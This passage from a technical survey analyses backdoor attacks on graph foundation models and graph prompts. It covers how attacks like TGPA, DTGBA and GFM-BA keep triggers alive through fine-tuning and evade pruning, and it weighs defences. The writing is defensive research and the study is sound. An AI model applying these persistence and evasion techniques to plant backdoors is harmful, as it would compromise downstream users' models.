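| The encoder | Possibly nothing | Triggered inputs no longer land near the target embedding |

Linear probing keeps the encoder frozen, so it doesn't change a triggered node's embedding. If that embedding is already close to the target embedding, the classifier inherits the backdoor. Extra clean labels may even help the attacker, because a better classifier is more likely to label the target embedding correctly.

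Prompt tuning also leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, but some prompts change the encoder's input. An All-in-One prompt could therefore weaken a trigger by accident, although tuning on clean data does not specifically encourage this. Lyu and colleagues measured the CrossBA success rates of at least 87% after tuning prompts on clean data, so prompt tuning did not remove this backdoor. Their theorem suggests that prompts may even help a backdoor transfer.

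Users have more control over a backdoor in the prompt because they can update the header, continue training the prompt or discard it. TGPA and DTGBA are designed to survive the first two.

### Training a prompt to withstand changes

TGPA trains a prompt and a trigger generator to work together on a frozen encoder. To make the result last, Lin and colleagues treat later fine-tuning as an unknown change $\delta$ to the prompt $p$. They train the prompt against the worst change of limited size:

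$$\min_{p,f}\; L_c(p,f) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L_b(p+\delta,f)$$

Here $f$ is the task header, $L_c$ is the loss on clean nodes and $L_b$ is the loss for classifying triggered nodes as the target class. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the backdoor surviving it.

For example, suppose the prompt is a single number and the trigger works whenever that number is above 1. Ordinary training might stop at 1.1, and a later change of −0.2 would then stop the trigger from working. If the trigger has to survive changes of up to 0.5, training must bring the number above 1.5.

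A real prompt has many numbers, so the attacker can't check every possible change. They approximate the worst change by taking several gradient steps that increase $L_b$, then update the prompt and header to reduce the combined loss. The trigger generator also trains against the altered prompt. Because the search may miss the worst change, the method doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives every change within the limit $\epsilon$.

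Lin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 500 and of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 10 on Cora. Higher values made the backdoor more persistent but initially reduced clean accuracy. They found the best balance at $\lambda = 50$ and $\epsilon = 5$.

### Updating TGPA's header

The main retraining tests use GraphPrompt, so updating the header means recalculating its class centres with new clean nodes. In a separate test, the user replaces the attacker's header with one built from clean data. The prompt stays compromised in both cases.

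| Dataset | ASR, original header | ASR, updated header | ASR, updated header, no resistance term | ASR, user's own header |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 91.3% | 76.3% | 41.0% | 81.0% |
| CiteSeer | 94.2% | 78.1% | 45.2% | 87.5% |
| PubMed | 88.3% | 74.6% | 37.6% | 81.0% |

The resistance term helps the attacker. With it, the attack kept 83% to 84% of its original success rate after the header update. On PubMed, which has three classes, the 37.6% without the term may be little better than chance.

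Lin and colleagues write that the success rate fell by less than 5%, but their tables show falls of 13.7 to 16.1 percentage points.

Updating the header also lowered accuracy for users with an uncompromised prompt. It fell from 73.7% to 67.6% on Cora, by 0.5 points on CiteSeer, and by 2.3 points on PubMed. A user who checked accuracy on held-out data would probably have kept the old header on Cora, leaving the full backdoor in place.

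Oddly, a header built entirely from clean data preserved more of the attack than an updated version of the attacker's header. The two tests may have used different numbers of clean examples. The comparison attacks' Cora results match almost to the decimal across the two tests, even though clean accuracy differs by five points. One set of results may be a copying error, so the gap between the two kinds of header deserves little weight.

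These tests don't cover headers with trainable weights, such as those used with All-in-One and GPPT. Gradient descent on such a header could move the class boundaries in ways that averaging embeddings can't.

### Updating the prompt

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the prompt on clean Cora data, with and without a header update. The caption of their table again reverses accuracy and ASR. With the order corrected, and the header-only results added, the success rates were:

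| What the user updates | ASR with the resistance term | ASR without it | Accuracy with the term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 88.6% | 73.2% |
| Prompt | 89.7% | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Header | 76.3% | 41.0% | 67.5% |
| Prompt and header | 80.1% | 39.1% | 67.3% |

The term is meant to protect against changes to the prompt, but without the term, fine-tuning the prompt lowered the attacker's score by only about three points. The term made a large difference only when the header changed, and the formula doesn't perturb the header.

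One possible explanation is that training against a changing prompt pushes triggered nodes further into the target class. The extra distance would also protect them when the class centres move. Another is that fine-tuning barely changed the prompt in this test, in which case the test is weak evidence of what would happen if a user trained for longer.

Instead of continuing to train a compromised prompt, a user with enough labels could train a new one from random values. This would remove the part of the backdoor that the attacker supplied and leave only whatever effect the trigger has on a clean prompt. It may be the simplest remedy, but Lin and colleagues did not test it.

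### DTGBA loses more

*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* tests DTGBA after a user fine-tunes GraphCLIP's prompt vector on ten clean examples per class, none of which the attacker has seen.

The same paper introduces a more persistent version, DTGBA++. During the attacker's training, it adds random noise to the prompt, with size limited by $\epsilon$, and randomly removes nodes and edges from the training graphs. Sampling changes at random takes less computation than TGPA's search for the most damaging change to the prompt, but it exposes the backdoor to less damaging changes.

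| Dataset | Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | GTA | 67.7% | 17.0% | 73.3% |
| Cora | DTGBA | 92.9% | 55.7% | 73.7% |
| Cora | DTGBA++, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 94.9% | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| Cora | DTGBA++, $\epsilon = 2$ | 98.6% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| CiteSeer | GTA | 65.4% | 4.6% | 73.1% |
| CiteSeer | DTGBA | 95.3% | 49.9% | 73.2% |
| CiteSeer | DTGBA++, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 95.0% | 50.2% | 73.2% |
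| CiteSeer | DTGBA++, $\epsilon = 5$ | 99.7% | 89.5% | 74.1% |

After fine-tuning, ordinary DTGBA kept 60% of its success rate on Cora and 52% on CiteSeer. Fine-tuning also raised the compromised prompt's accuracy on Cora from 68.0% to 73.7%, which gives the user a good reason to fine-tune. Under TGPA, fine-tuning lowered the user's accuracy.

Most of DTGBA++'s gain seems to come from the noise. On CiteSeer, removing nodes and edges and adding noise of size 0.5 barely changed the result. Persistence improved substantially only when the attacker raised the noise limit to 3 or more.

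Some of the remaining success on Cora may come from DTGBA's rewritten texts instead of the prompt. Many of those texts resemble the target class, so clean fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily correct the predictions. Few of the rewritten CiteSeer texts resemble the target class, so the 89.5% success rate there is better evidence that the backdoor persists.

Attacks said to survive prompt fine-tuning can weaken by very different amounts. TGPA lost less than two points when the user fine-tuned the prompt on Cora, compared with 37 for DTGBA. The experiments used different encoders, prompts and amounts of data, so the difference doesn't show that TGPA is the more persistent attack.

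### Why clean fine-tuning can miss a trigger

Fine-tuning the encoder can change the mapping that sends triggered inputs to the target embedding, but it doesn't have to. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the user's clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, both with respect to the encoder's weights $\theta$. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

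A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor only if the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss have a negative dot product. If the dot product is zero, the backdoor loss stays about the same, and if it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor.

Graph convolutional networks have a simple case in which part of this product is exactly zero. Let $x_u$ be the features of node $u$, and let $S_{vu}$ be the weight that node $v$ gives to $u$ when it combines its neighbours. The first layer computes

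$$m_v = \sum_u S_{vu}\,x_u, \qquad z_v = m_v W$$

before it applies the nonlinear function. The gradient for the weight that connects input feature $j$ to hidden dimension $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \sum_v m_{vj}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{vk}}$$

Suppose feature $j$ records a rare word that appears in no node within two edges of a labelled node. Then $m_{vj}$ is zero wherever a two-layer network could produce a gradient, so row $j$ of the weight matrix receives no gradient, however many epochs the user trains for. A trigger that contains the word therefore makes the same contribution to the first layer as it did before fine-tuning.

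Then only weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training, changes the row. With learning rate 0.001 and decay 0.1, each step multiplies the row's weights by $1 - 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.9999$. After 1,000 steps, about 90% of each weight remains ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$).

The choice of optimiser can change this result completely. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, distinguish true weight decay from a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is equivalent for standard stochastic gradient descent but not for Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. When the gradient comes only from the penalty, its size largely cancels out, and Adam initially moves the weight by about the full learning rate.

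A weight of 0.05 would then lose about 0.001 per step at first, and by a rough calculation almost nothing would be left after 100 steps. Even a very small penalty would have this effect. Loshchilov and Hutter noted in 2017 that common software libraries implemented the penalty but called it weight decay, so two users with the same nominal settings could get very different results. The 90% figure holds for AdamW, the decoupled version.

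This calculation is illustrative and does not measure any attack. Even if the first-layer weights for the trigger stay unchanged, clean training changes the later layers, which may respond differently to the same signal. Many triggers also contain common words. The default GCBA-poisoning trigger changes about 430 of Cora's features, and at least one of them very likely appears near a labelled paper.

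The argument is weaker still for dense features. CrossBA compresses each node's features to 100 numbers, most of which are probably nonzero for most nodes. Plain gradient descent could leave a trigger unaffected if the trigger's features were perpendicular to every combined vector $m_v$ that receives a gradient. But five labelled Cora papers per class, with about four neighbours each, give up to 175 such vectors, which could easily span all 100 dimensions.

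### Anchoring a trigger to stable weights

Some attacks on language models use rare words as triggers because fine-tuning on ordinary text seldom updates the weights for those words. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* cites this as the inspiration for the part of GFM-BA that protects the backdoor from fine-tuning.

In a preliminary test for GFM-BA, a two-layer GCN was pretrained on four graphs and fine-tuned on Cora for 500 epochs. Most weights changed very little, but a few changed a lot. GFM-BA therefore looks for triggers that depend mainly on the stable weights. The attack doesn't alter the encoder, so the attacker can only adjust the trigger generator.

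The attacker doesn't know the user's task and first has to guess which weights it will change. They do this with mixed graphs, each a blend of two pretraining graphs:

$$A^{\text{mix}} = \lambda A_i + (1-\lambda) M A_j M^\top, \qquad X^{\text{mix}} = \lambda X_i + (1-\lambda) M X_j$$

Here $A$ holds a graph's edges and $X$ its features. The matrix $M$ matches the nodes of one graph with similar nodes in the other, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, which gives both graphs equal weight. The mixed graphs simulate domains that the encoder hasn't seen.

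The attacker then scores each weight $\theta_k$ with a formula from model pruning:

$$I(\theta_k) = \left(g_k\theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_k H_k\Theta\right)^2$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss on the mixed graphs, $H_k$ is a row of second derivatives and $\Theta$ contains all the weights. The attacker makes five copies of the encoder and adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights in each copy, typically about 10% of a weight's size. The generator trains to keep the backdoor loss low on average across the copies and to keep it from varying much between them. An attacker would thus discard a trigger that works only with the exact original weights.

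The score is an imperfect guide to what fine-tuning will change, because it estimates how much removing a weight would change the loss, not how far training would move the weight. For example, if we ignore the second derivatives, a weight of 0.001 with gradient 2 scores far lower than a weight of 1 with gradient 0.1. But the first step of gradient descent would move the smaller weight twenty times as far.

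The paper also offers a proposition in support of anchoring. It starts with directions of weight change that have no first-order effect on the output for at least one input, then concludes that each direction has such an input. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that the input can be a working trigger or that a user's fine-tuning will follow one of those directions.

### A mild test of encoder fine-tuning

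To test persistence, the paper fine-tuned the encoders of SAMGPT and MDGPT at a learning rate of 0.001, with five labelled examples per class. In the figures below, an attack succeeds if it sends triggered nodes to a single class, whichever it is.

| Model | Dataset | CrossBA before | CrossBA after | GFM-BA before | GFM-BA after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAMGPT | Cora | 95.2% | 90.5% | 100% | 98.7% |
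| SAMGPT | Photo | 96.8% | 87.4% | 100% | 96.0% |
| SAMGPT | Computers | 92.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| MDGPT | Cora | 95.1% | 93.8% | 100% | 99.3% |
| MDGPT | Photo | 82.6% | 78.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| MDGPT | Computers | 82.0% | 79.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

GFM-BA lost 0.6 to 4.0 points after fine-tuning, while CrossBA, which has no protection against fine-tuning, lost 0.6 to 9.4. On Computers with SAMGPT, CrossBA lost slightly less than GFM-BA. In every row, CrossBA's loss was smaller than the standard deviation of its results after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning weakened both attacks too little for this test to show how much anchoring matters.

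Small training sets may be part of the reason. Five examples per class means 35 labelled nodes on Cora and 50 on Computers. The paper reports 500 epochs for its preliminary test but doesn't report the number for this one. In an ablation on Photo and Computers, GFM-BA was less persistent without the anchoring loss, so anchoring probably has some effect.

GFM-BA might also have survived without anchoring because it uses responses that the encoder learned from clean data, which fine-tuning on a related task may preserve or strengthen. The generator also makes trigger nodes resemble the victim node, so the triggers are unlikely to depend on features missing from clean neighbourhoods. The zero-gradient argument therefore probably doesn't explain this result.

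The two GCBA versions that aim at cluster centres lost 6.9 to 13.2 points on Cora and Photo with SAMGPT. On Computers, the paper reports drops of 6.6 and 5.6 points, but those match the starting rates for a different model, GCOPE. Measured from SAMGPT's starting rates, the drops would be 37.8 and 27.4 points, which would make fine-tuning much more effective against GCBA than the paper suggests. Alternatively, the rates after fine-tuning may belong to GCOPE.

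The success measure is also generous, because the attack would still score 100% if fine-tuning moved all the triggered nodes from one class to another. An attacker who had already identified the trigger for a particular class might then have to start querying again. The paper doesn't report how often triggered nodes stayed in the attacker's chosen class after fine-tuning.

### Longer training

A harder test would fine-tune every weight of a compromised contrastive encoder for many epochs, with hundreds of labels per class. It would also vary the learning rate and optimiser, and report clean accuracy and the flipping rate alongside the ASR. None of the fine-tuning experiments above comes close to this. They also don't include GCBA-poisoning, so it is unclear how long a backdoor learned from poisoned pretraining data would survive fine-tuning.

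The nearest substitute comes from continual learning, in which a model learns a long series of tasks. In *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker controlled only the first task, and the model then trained on clean data for the rest. The series had 35 two-class tasks on CoraFull, a larger citation dataset, and 20 on Reddit.

The researchers adapted GCBA to this supervised setting as a baseline. Its final success rate was only 3% to 6% when the model had to choose among all the classes it had seen. The rate was 54% to 69% when they told the model which task each input came from, which left it only two classes to choose between. If half the inputs were already in the target class, GCBA would have flipped only about 8% to 37% of the others.

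Long training therefore seems to have removed most of the GCBA backdoor, but the models also lost much of their legitimate knowledge. In the harder setting on CoraFull, one GCBA victim ended with 18.8% clean accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the same system without poisoning. The fall in ASR could reflect this general collapse as much as a weakness specific to the backdoor.

BadGCL, the attack that Li and colleagues designed for this setting, finished above 95% in the same tests while clean accuracy stayed close to normal. The attacker chooses a trigger whose gradient resembles that of the clean first task, aiming for a positive dot product between the two. Later training that preserves the first task therefore tends to preserve the backdoor too. Another loss keeps the trigger's effect similar from one message-passing layer to the next.

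This gives an attacker a second route to persistence. Clean training can leave a rare-feature trigger intact by ignoring it, but it can support BadGCL's trigger and so help it survive. However, the systems in these tests are designed to limit forgetting, for instance by replaying old data or restricting changes to important weights. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded encoder in the ordinary way has no such mechanism. BadGCL's attacker also needs labels from the first task, which an attacker on contrastive pretraining doesn't have.

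## Detecting and removing these backdoors

Clean fine-tuning can leave much of a backdoor in place, so a user may prefer to look for the trigger or the altered component. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* distinguishes two kinds of stealth: the model can behave normally on clean inputs, and the trigger can look ordinary enough to escape detection. An attack can have one without the other, so the right check depends on what the attacker has hidden.

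A user can test the first kind by comparing the model's accuracy with that of the original encoder or with published benchmarks. This would probably expose GCBA-crafting on Cora, where it lowers accuracy by about nine points, but not GCBA-poisoning, which lowered accuracy by at most one point on any dataset. GCBA-poisoning's weakness is its trigger, a paper with about 430 altered words, which a user can find only by examining the graph's nodes and edges. GFM-BA is stealthy in both ways, because it does not change the weights and makes each trigger resemble the node it attaches to.

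### Checksums and weight inspection

A checksum shows whether a file matches the one its publisher released. It can catch GCBA-crafting when the attacker passes off an altered copy of someone else's encoder, but not CrossBA or a compromised prompt if the attacker is the publisher.

Checksums and weight inspection cannot find a natural backdoor, because the weights are exactly what ordinary training produced and are the same whether or not an attacker has found a trigger.

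A defender could search for triggers instead. Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, looks for a small change that moves inputs from other classes into a given class. This kind of search could find a natural trigger, but that wouldn't prove tampering, since ordinary models have them too. The search also needs a downstream classifier, because an encoder alone has no classes.

Song and colleagues argue that a graph version of Neural Cleanse would not work against Krait because it measures the difference between a trigger and the subgraph that the trigger replaces, whereas Krait adds nodes without replacing any. They also expect its search to be too slow on large graphs, but they did not test it.

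### Why more subsampling can help the attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested random subsampling against GCBA-poisoning. The person training the encoder keeps a share $\mu$ of the nodes and masks a share $1-\mu$ of the remaining nodes' features. They repeat this to produce many smaller graphs and train the encoder on each in turn. As $\mu$ decreased, the attack success rate (ASR) first fell and then rose.

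Light subsampling removes some triggers and keeps most of the useful structure. At $\mu = 0.8$, a poisoned node and its trigger are both kept 64% of the time. Removing some triggers has a limited effect on the attack, however, because it worked about as well when Zhang and colleagues poisoned far fewer nodes.

Heavy subsampling also removes genuine neighbours, which gives a surviving trigger more influence, as edge dropping does. At $\mu = 0.2$, if a poisoned node with four genuine neighbours survives along with its trigger, there is a 41% chance that all four neighbours are gone ($0.8^4$). If they are, the trigger supplies half of the node's new value under plain averaging, instead of a sixth. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that subsampling eventually disrupts the graph so much that even a few triggers can have a strong effect.

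The published plot shows only the ASR, so part of the rise might have another cause. Heavy subsampling could have produced a poor encoder, which would cause more nodes to be classified as the target class with or without a trigger.

Zhang and colleagues did not use subsampling against GCBA-crafting or GCBA-natural because the original training graph is clean in those attacks. Song and colleagues consider a related defence that classifies many random samples of each input and takes a majority vote. They reject it because it takes too much computation, but this is less of a problem for a user checking only a few suspicious inputs.

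### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Connected nodes often have similar features, so a user can defend against backdoors by removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features. This defence, called purification or pruning, doesn't require retraining the encoder. It is well suited to triggers attached by a single edge, because removing that edge disconnects the whole trigger.

Zhang and colleagues removed edges between nodes with no features in common, both before training the classifier and at test time. On Cora with GRACE, this partly reduced the success of GCBA-crafting and GCBA-natural when the trigger altered few features, but failed when it altered many.

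A trigger with more words is more likely to pass this test because it is more likely to share a word with the paper it is attached to. If a paper uses 18 of Cora's 1,433 words and the trigger's words are random, a 30-word trigger would share none of them about 68% of the time, and the defence would cut it off. A 230-word trigger would share none only about 4% of the time. The extra words make the trigger more conspicuous to a person, and counting the words in each node might catch it, since few papers would have 230.

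The tests of GFM-BA use cosine similarity and remove edges that score below 0.1. For example, suppose the victim's features are $(1,1,0,0)$. A trigger with features $(0,0,1,1)$ has a similarity of zero, so the defence removes it. If the attacker changes the trigger to $(0.5,0,1,1)$, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}\times 1.5} \approx 0.24$$

and the edge stays. The trigger keeps its last two features and only needs a slight resemblance to the victim. GFM-BA trains its generator to produce this resemblance.

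Raising the threshold would also remove genuine edges. Two 18-word papers with one word in common have a similarity of 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove an edge between them. At a threshold of 0.3, they would need six words in common to keep it.

The table shows success rates before and after purification for selected tests. Success means moving triggered nodes to a single class, no matter which.

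| Model | Dataset | CrossBA before | CrossBA after | GFM-BA before | GFM-BA after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCOPE | Cora | 100% | 52.04% | 100% | 100% |
| GCOPE | Photo | 74.00% | 67.20% | 93.20% | 100% |
| GCOPE | Computers | 79.80% | 48.80% | 94.40% | 100% |
| SAMGPT | Cora | 95.24% | 70.28% | 100% | 88.28% |
| SAMGPT | PubMed | 100% | 74.08% | 100% | 93.62% |
| SAMGPT | Photo | 96.80% | 67.80% | 100% | 86.00% |
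| MDGPT | Cora | 95.14% | 47.76% | 100% | 81.30% |
| MDGPT | Photo | 82.60% | 35.40% | 98.40% | 89.60% |

GFM-BA is harder to remove than CrossBA in these tests. Its average lead after purification across the five datasets was about 37 points on GCOPE and MDGPT and 20 points on SAMGPT. One likely reason is that GFM-BA fits a trigger to each node, whereas CrossBA uses the same trigger everywhere.

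GFM-BA's perfect scores on GCOPE are suspicious because purification appears to have improved the attack on Photo and Computers. Purification may have removed genuine neighbours and left the trigger with more influence, or it may have damaged the graph so badly that the model put nearly every node in one class, which would count as complete success under this measure. Clean accuracy after purification would help distinguish these explanations, but the results include clean accuracy only for unpurified graphs.

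The measure also makes a successful defence look weaker than it is, because it counts nodes that the model would assign to that class even without a trigger. On Cora with SAMGPT, purification lowered the measure for the two GCBA variants from about 61% to 38% and 29%, so it may have stopped at least one of them almost entirely.

CrossBA did better in its original tests, where Lyu and colleagues used PruneG, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes and then discards the smaller piece if the graph splits in two. CrossBA's success rate stayed above 70% throughout, and above 90% when the pretraining graph came from another domain. The GCBA variants stayed below 50% in those cross-domain tests. Lyu and colleagues found that CrossBA's trigger edges joined nodes about as similar as those on genuine edges, while the GCBA triggers had little similarity to their neighbours.

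### GNNGuard

GNNGuard builds a similar check into the encoder. It gives messages between dissimilar nodes less weight, removes edges below a threshold, and carries some of this information from one layer to the next. The table shows the ASR Zhang and colleagues measured for GCBA against GNNGuard, with the accuracy drop in points in brackets.

| Dataset | GRACE | GCA | CCA-SSG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
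| Cora | 68.0% (8.6) | 52.8% (5.6) | 78.8% (7.3) |
| CiteSeer | 57.5% (6.4) | 57.9% (8.0) | 58.8% (3.9) |
| DBLP | 95.9% (1.8) | 100% (1.0) | 98.2% (2.5) |
| BlogCatalog | 88.4% (0.2) | 61.9% (−2.6) | 87.1% (−0.3) |
| Flickr | 54.8% (9.1) | 100% (8.6) | 100% (8.9) |

Zhang and colleagues do not say which of the three GCBA attacks this was. On Cora with GRACE, all three had success rates of at least 96% without GNNGuard, so a fall to 68.0% is large whichever one they used. GNNGuard had little effect on DBLP, and on Flickr it helped only with GRACE.

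The attackers also adapted to the defence by starting the trigger as a copy of the victim node. If the trigger copies a paper's 18 words and adds 14 more, its cosine similarity to the paper is still 0.75. The attack might have done worse without this change.

Lyu and colleagues did not test GNNGuard or random subsampling because both involve training the encoder, which they considered impractical for graph prompt users. Song and colleagues also rejected GNNGuard as a defence against Krait without testing it. They argue that GNNGuard targets node classification, whereas All-in-One classifies whole subgraphs, and that prompt tuning can adapt the trigger's links. They also cite work that found GNNGuard to be about 12 to 303 times slower than other defences. That matters for large graphs, but it doesn't show that the trigger would evade GNNGuard.

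### Defences against compromised prompts

Song and colleagues tested two other defences against Krait. GNN-SVD replaces each subgraph's adjacency matrix with a rank-10 approximation, which is meant to remove unusual edges. NoisyGNN adds random noise to either the features or the embedding. The table gives success rates for the one-to-one attack on Cora with an encoder pretrained on CiteSeer.

| Trigger method | No defence | GNN-SVD | Noise in features | Noise in embedding |
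|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoke | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interact | 62.2% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Modify | 59.6% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The all-to-one attack also stayed at 100% in every test. Song and colleagues suggest that the defences sometimes strengthened Krait, but if each of the five trials had 45 triggered nodes, the largest increase in the table would be only about ten of the 225 nodes.

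The defences may have been too mild. Clean accuracy stayed near 86.7%, with no sign that the noise affected the model much. A rank-10 approximation leaves any subgraph with ten or fewer nodes unchanged. In the Invoke test, the average difference in homophily between clean and triggered inputs rose from 3.0 to 7.7 points, so GNN-SVD did alter some graphs. It did not stop the attack, but it may have made the triggered inputs easier to recognise.

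Song and colleagues recommend watching for inputs with unusually high confidence and many links, and plotting embeddings to find nodes clustered near class boundaries. They acknowledge that most clean inputs also have confidence scores close to 1, so confidence alone would produce many false alarms. They also advise service providers not to let users create separate prompts for arbitrary groups of nodes. This would block Interact and Modify but not Invoke, the strongest method for one-to-one attacks, because the attacker prepares its trigger outside the provider's system.

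TGPA leaves the encoder clean, so checking the encoder won't reveal the backdoor. However, Lin and colleagues' objective has no term that makes the trigger resemble its neighbours, so nothing in the design specifically protects the trigger from pruning. A simpler check could also work on Cora and CiteSeer, where real features are binary but TGPA's trigger features need not be. A user could reject nodes with any feature value other than zero or one, although an attacker could respond by switching to binary triggers.

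DTGBA would pass that check because its structure trigger uses real texts from the graph. A cosine threshold of 0.1 would probably remove few of its edges, since language-model embeddings of texts on related subjects tend to be fairly similar.

### Attackers chose the defences

The researchers who designed these attacks also tested defences against them, mostly using defences built for supervised graph models. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote that no defence had been designed specifically for contrastive learning. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues found none for their setting, and Song and colleagues wrote that defences against graph backdoors were at an early stage.

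The tests of CrossBA and GFM-BA favour the attacker. Both attacks train their triggers to resemble neighbouring nodes, and are then tested against a pruning defence that relies on dissimilarity to detect them. The defender doesn't get to adapt to the attack. The results show that simple pruning isn't enough, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a purpose-built defence could work.

### What a user could adapt

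Most possible defences require something that a person who downloads an encoder or prompt may not have:

| Defence | What the user needs | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A trusted record of the original file | Natural triggers and dishonest publishers |
| Random subsampling | The pretraining graph and the means to retrain | Triggers that survive in the smaller graphs |
| Edge pruning | Every node's features, including at test time | Triggers that resemble their neighbours |
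| GNNGuard | The ability to change and usually retrain the encoder | Triggers that resemble their neighbours |
| A new prompt and task header | Labelled clean data | Backdoors in the encoder and natural triggers |
| Distillation | A clean graph, computing power and the right to copy the model | Natural triggers |

A user could adapt an idea from supervised graph models and look for nodes that are too similar. GFM-BA's three identical trigger nodes should stand out in a citation network, and the search would not require labels or retraining. But an attacker could vary the three nodes slightly, and GCBA's single-node trigger has no other trigger node to resemble. A detector that learns what triggers look like would need examples of them.

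Distillation would remove more of the attacker's work. The user trains a new encoder to reproduce the old one's embeddings on clean data, then discards the old one. Unlike in fine-tuning, the new encoder can start from random weights, so a planted response to a rare feature doesn't automatically carry over. Zhang and colleagues note that distillation easily mitigates SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack on image encoders. For graphs, the user would need more than a few labelled papers, because the clean data must be varied enough to preserve the encoder's general abilities.

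Distillation may not remove natural triggers, because the new encoder could learn the same responses from clean data. GCBA-natural transferred well between contrastive methods on Cora, and an encoder trained to copy the original might be at least as vulnerable as one trained with a different method.

A user could also remove one edge at a time from a suspicious node and see whether the predicted class changes. This would catch a trigger attached by a single edge even if its features looked ordinary, and the test needs no labels or retraining. A node with 40 genuine neighbours and one trigger requires 41 extra predictions. Some clean nodes near a class boundary would also change class when they lost an edge, and an attacker could attach two triggers so that removing either one made no difference.
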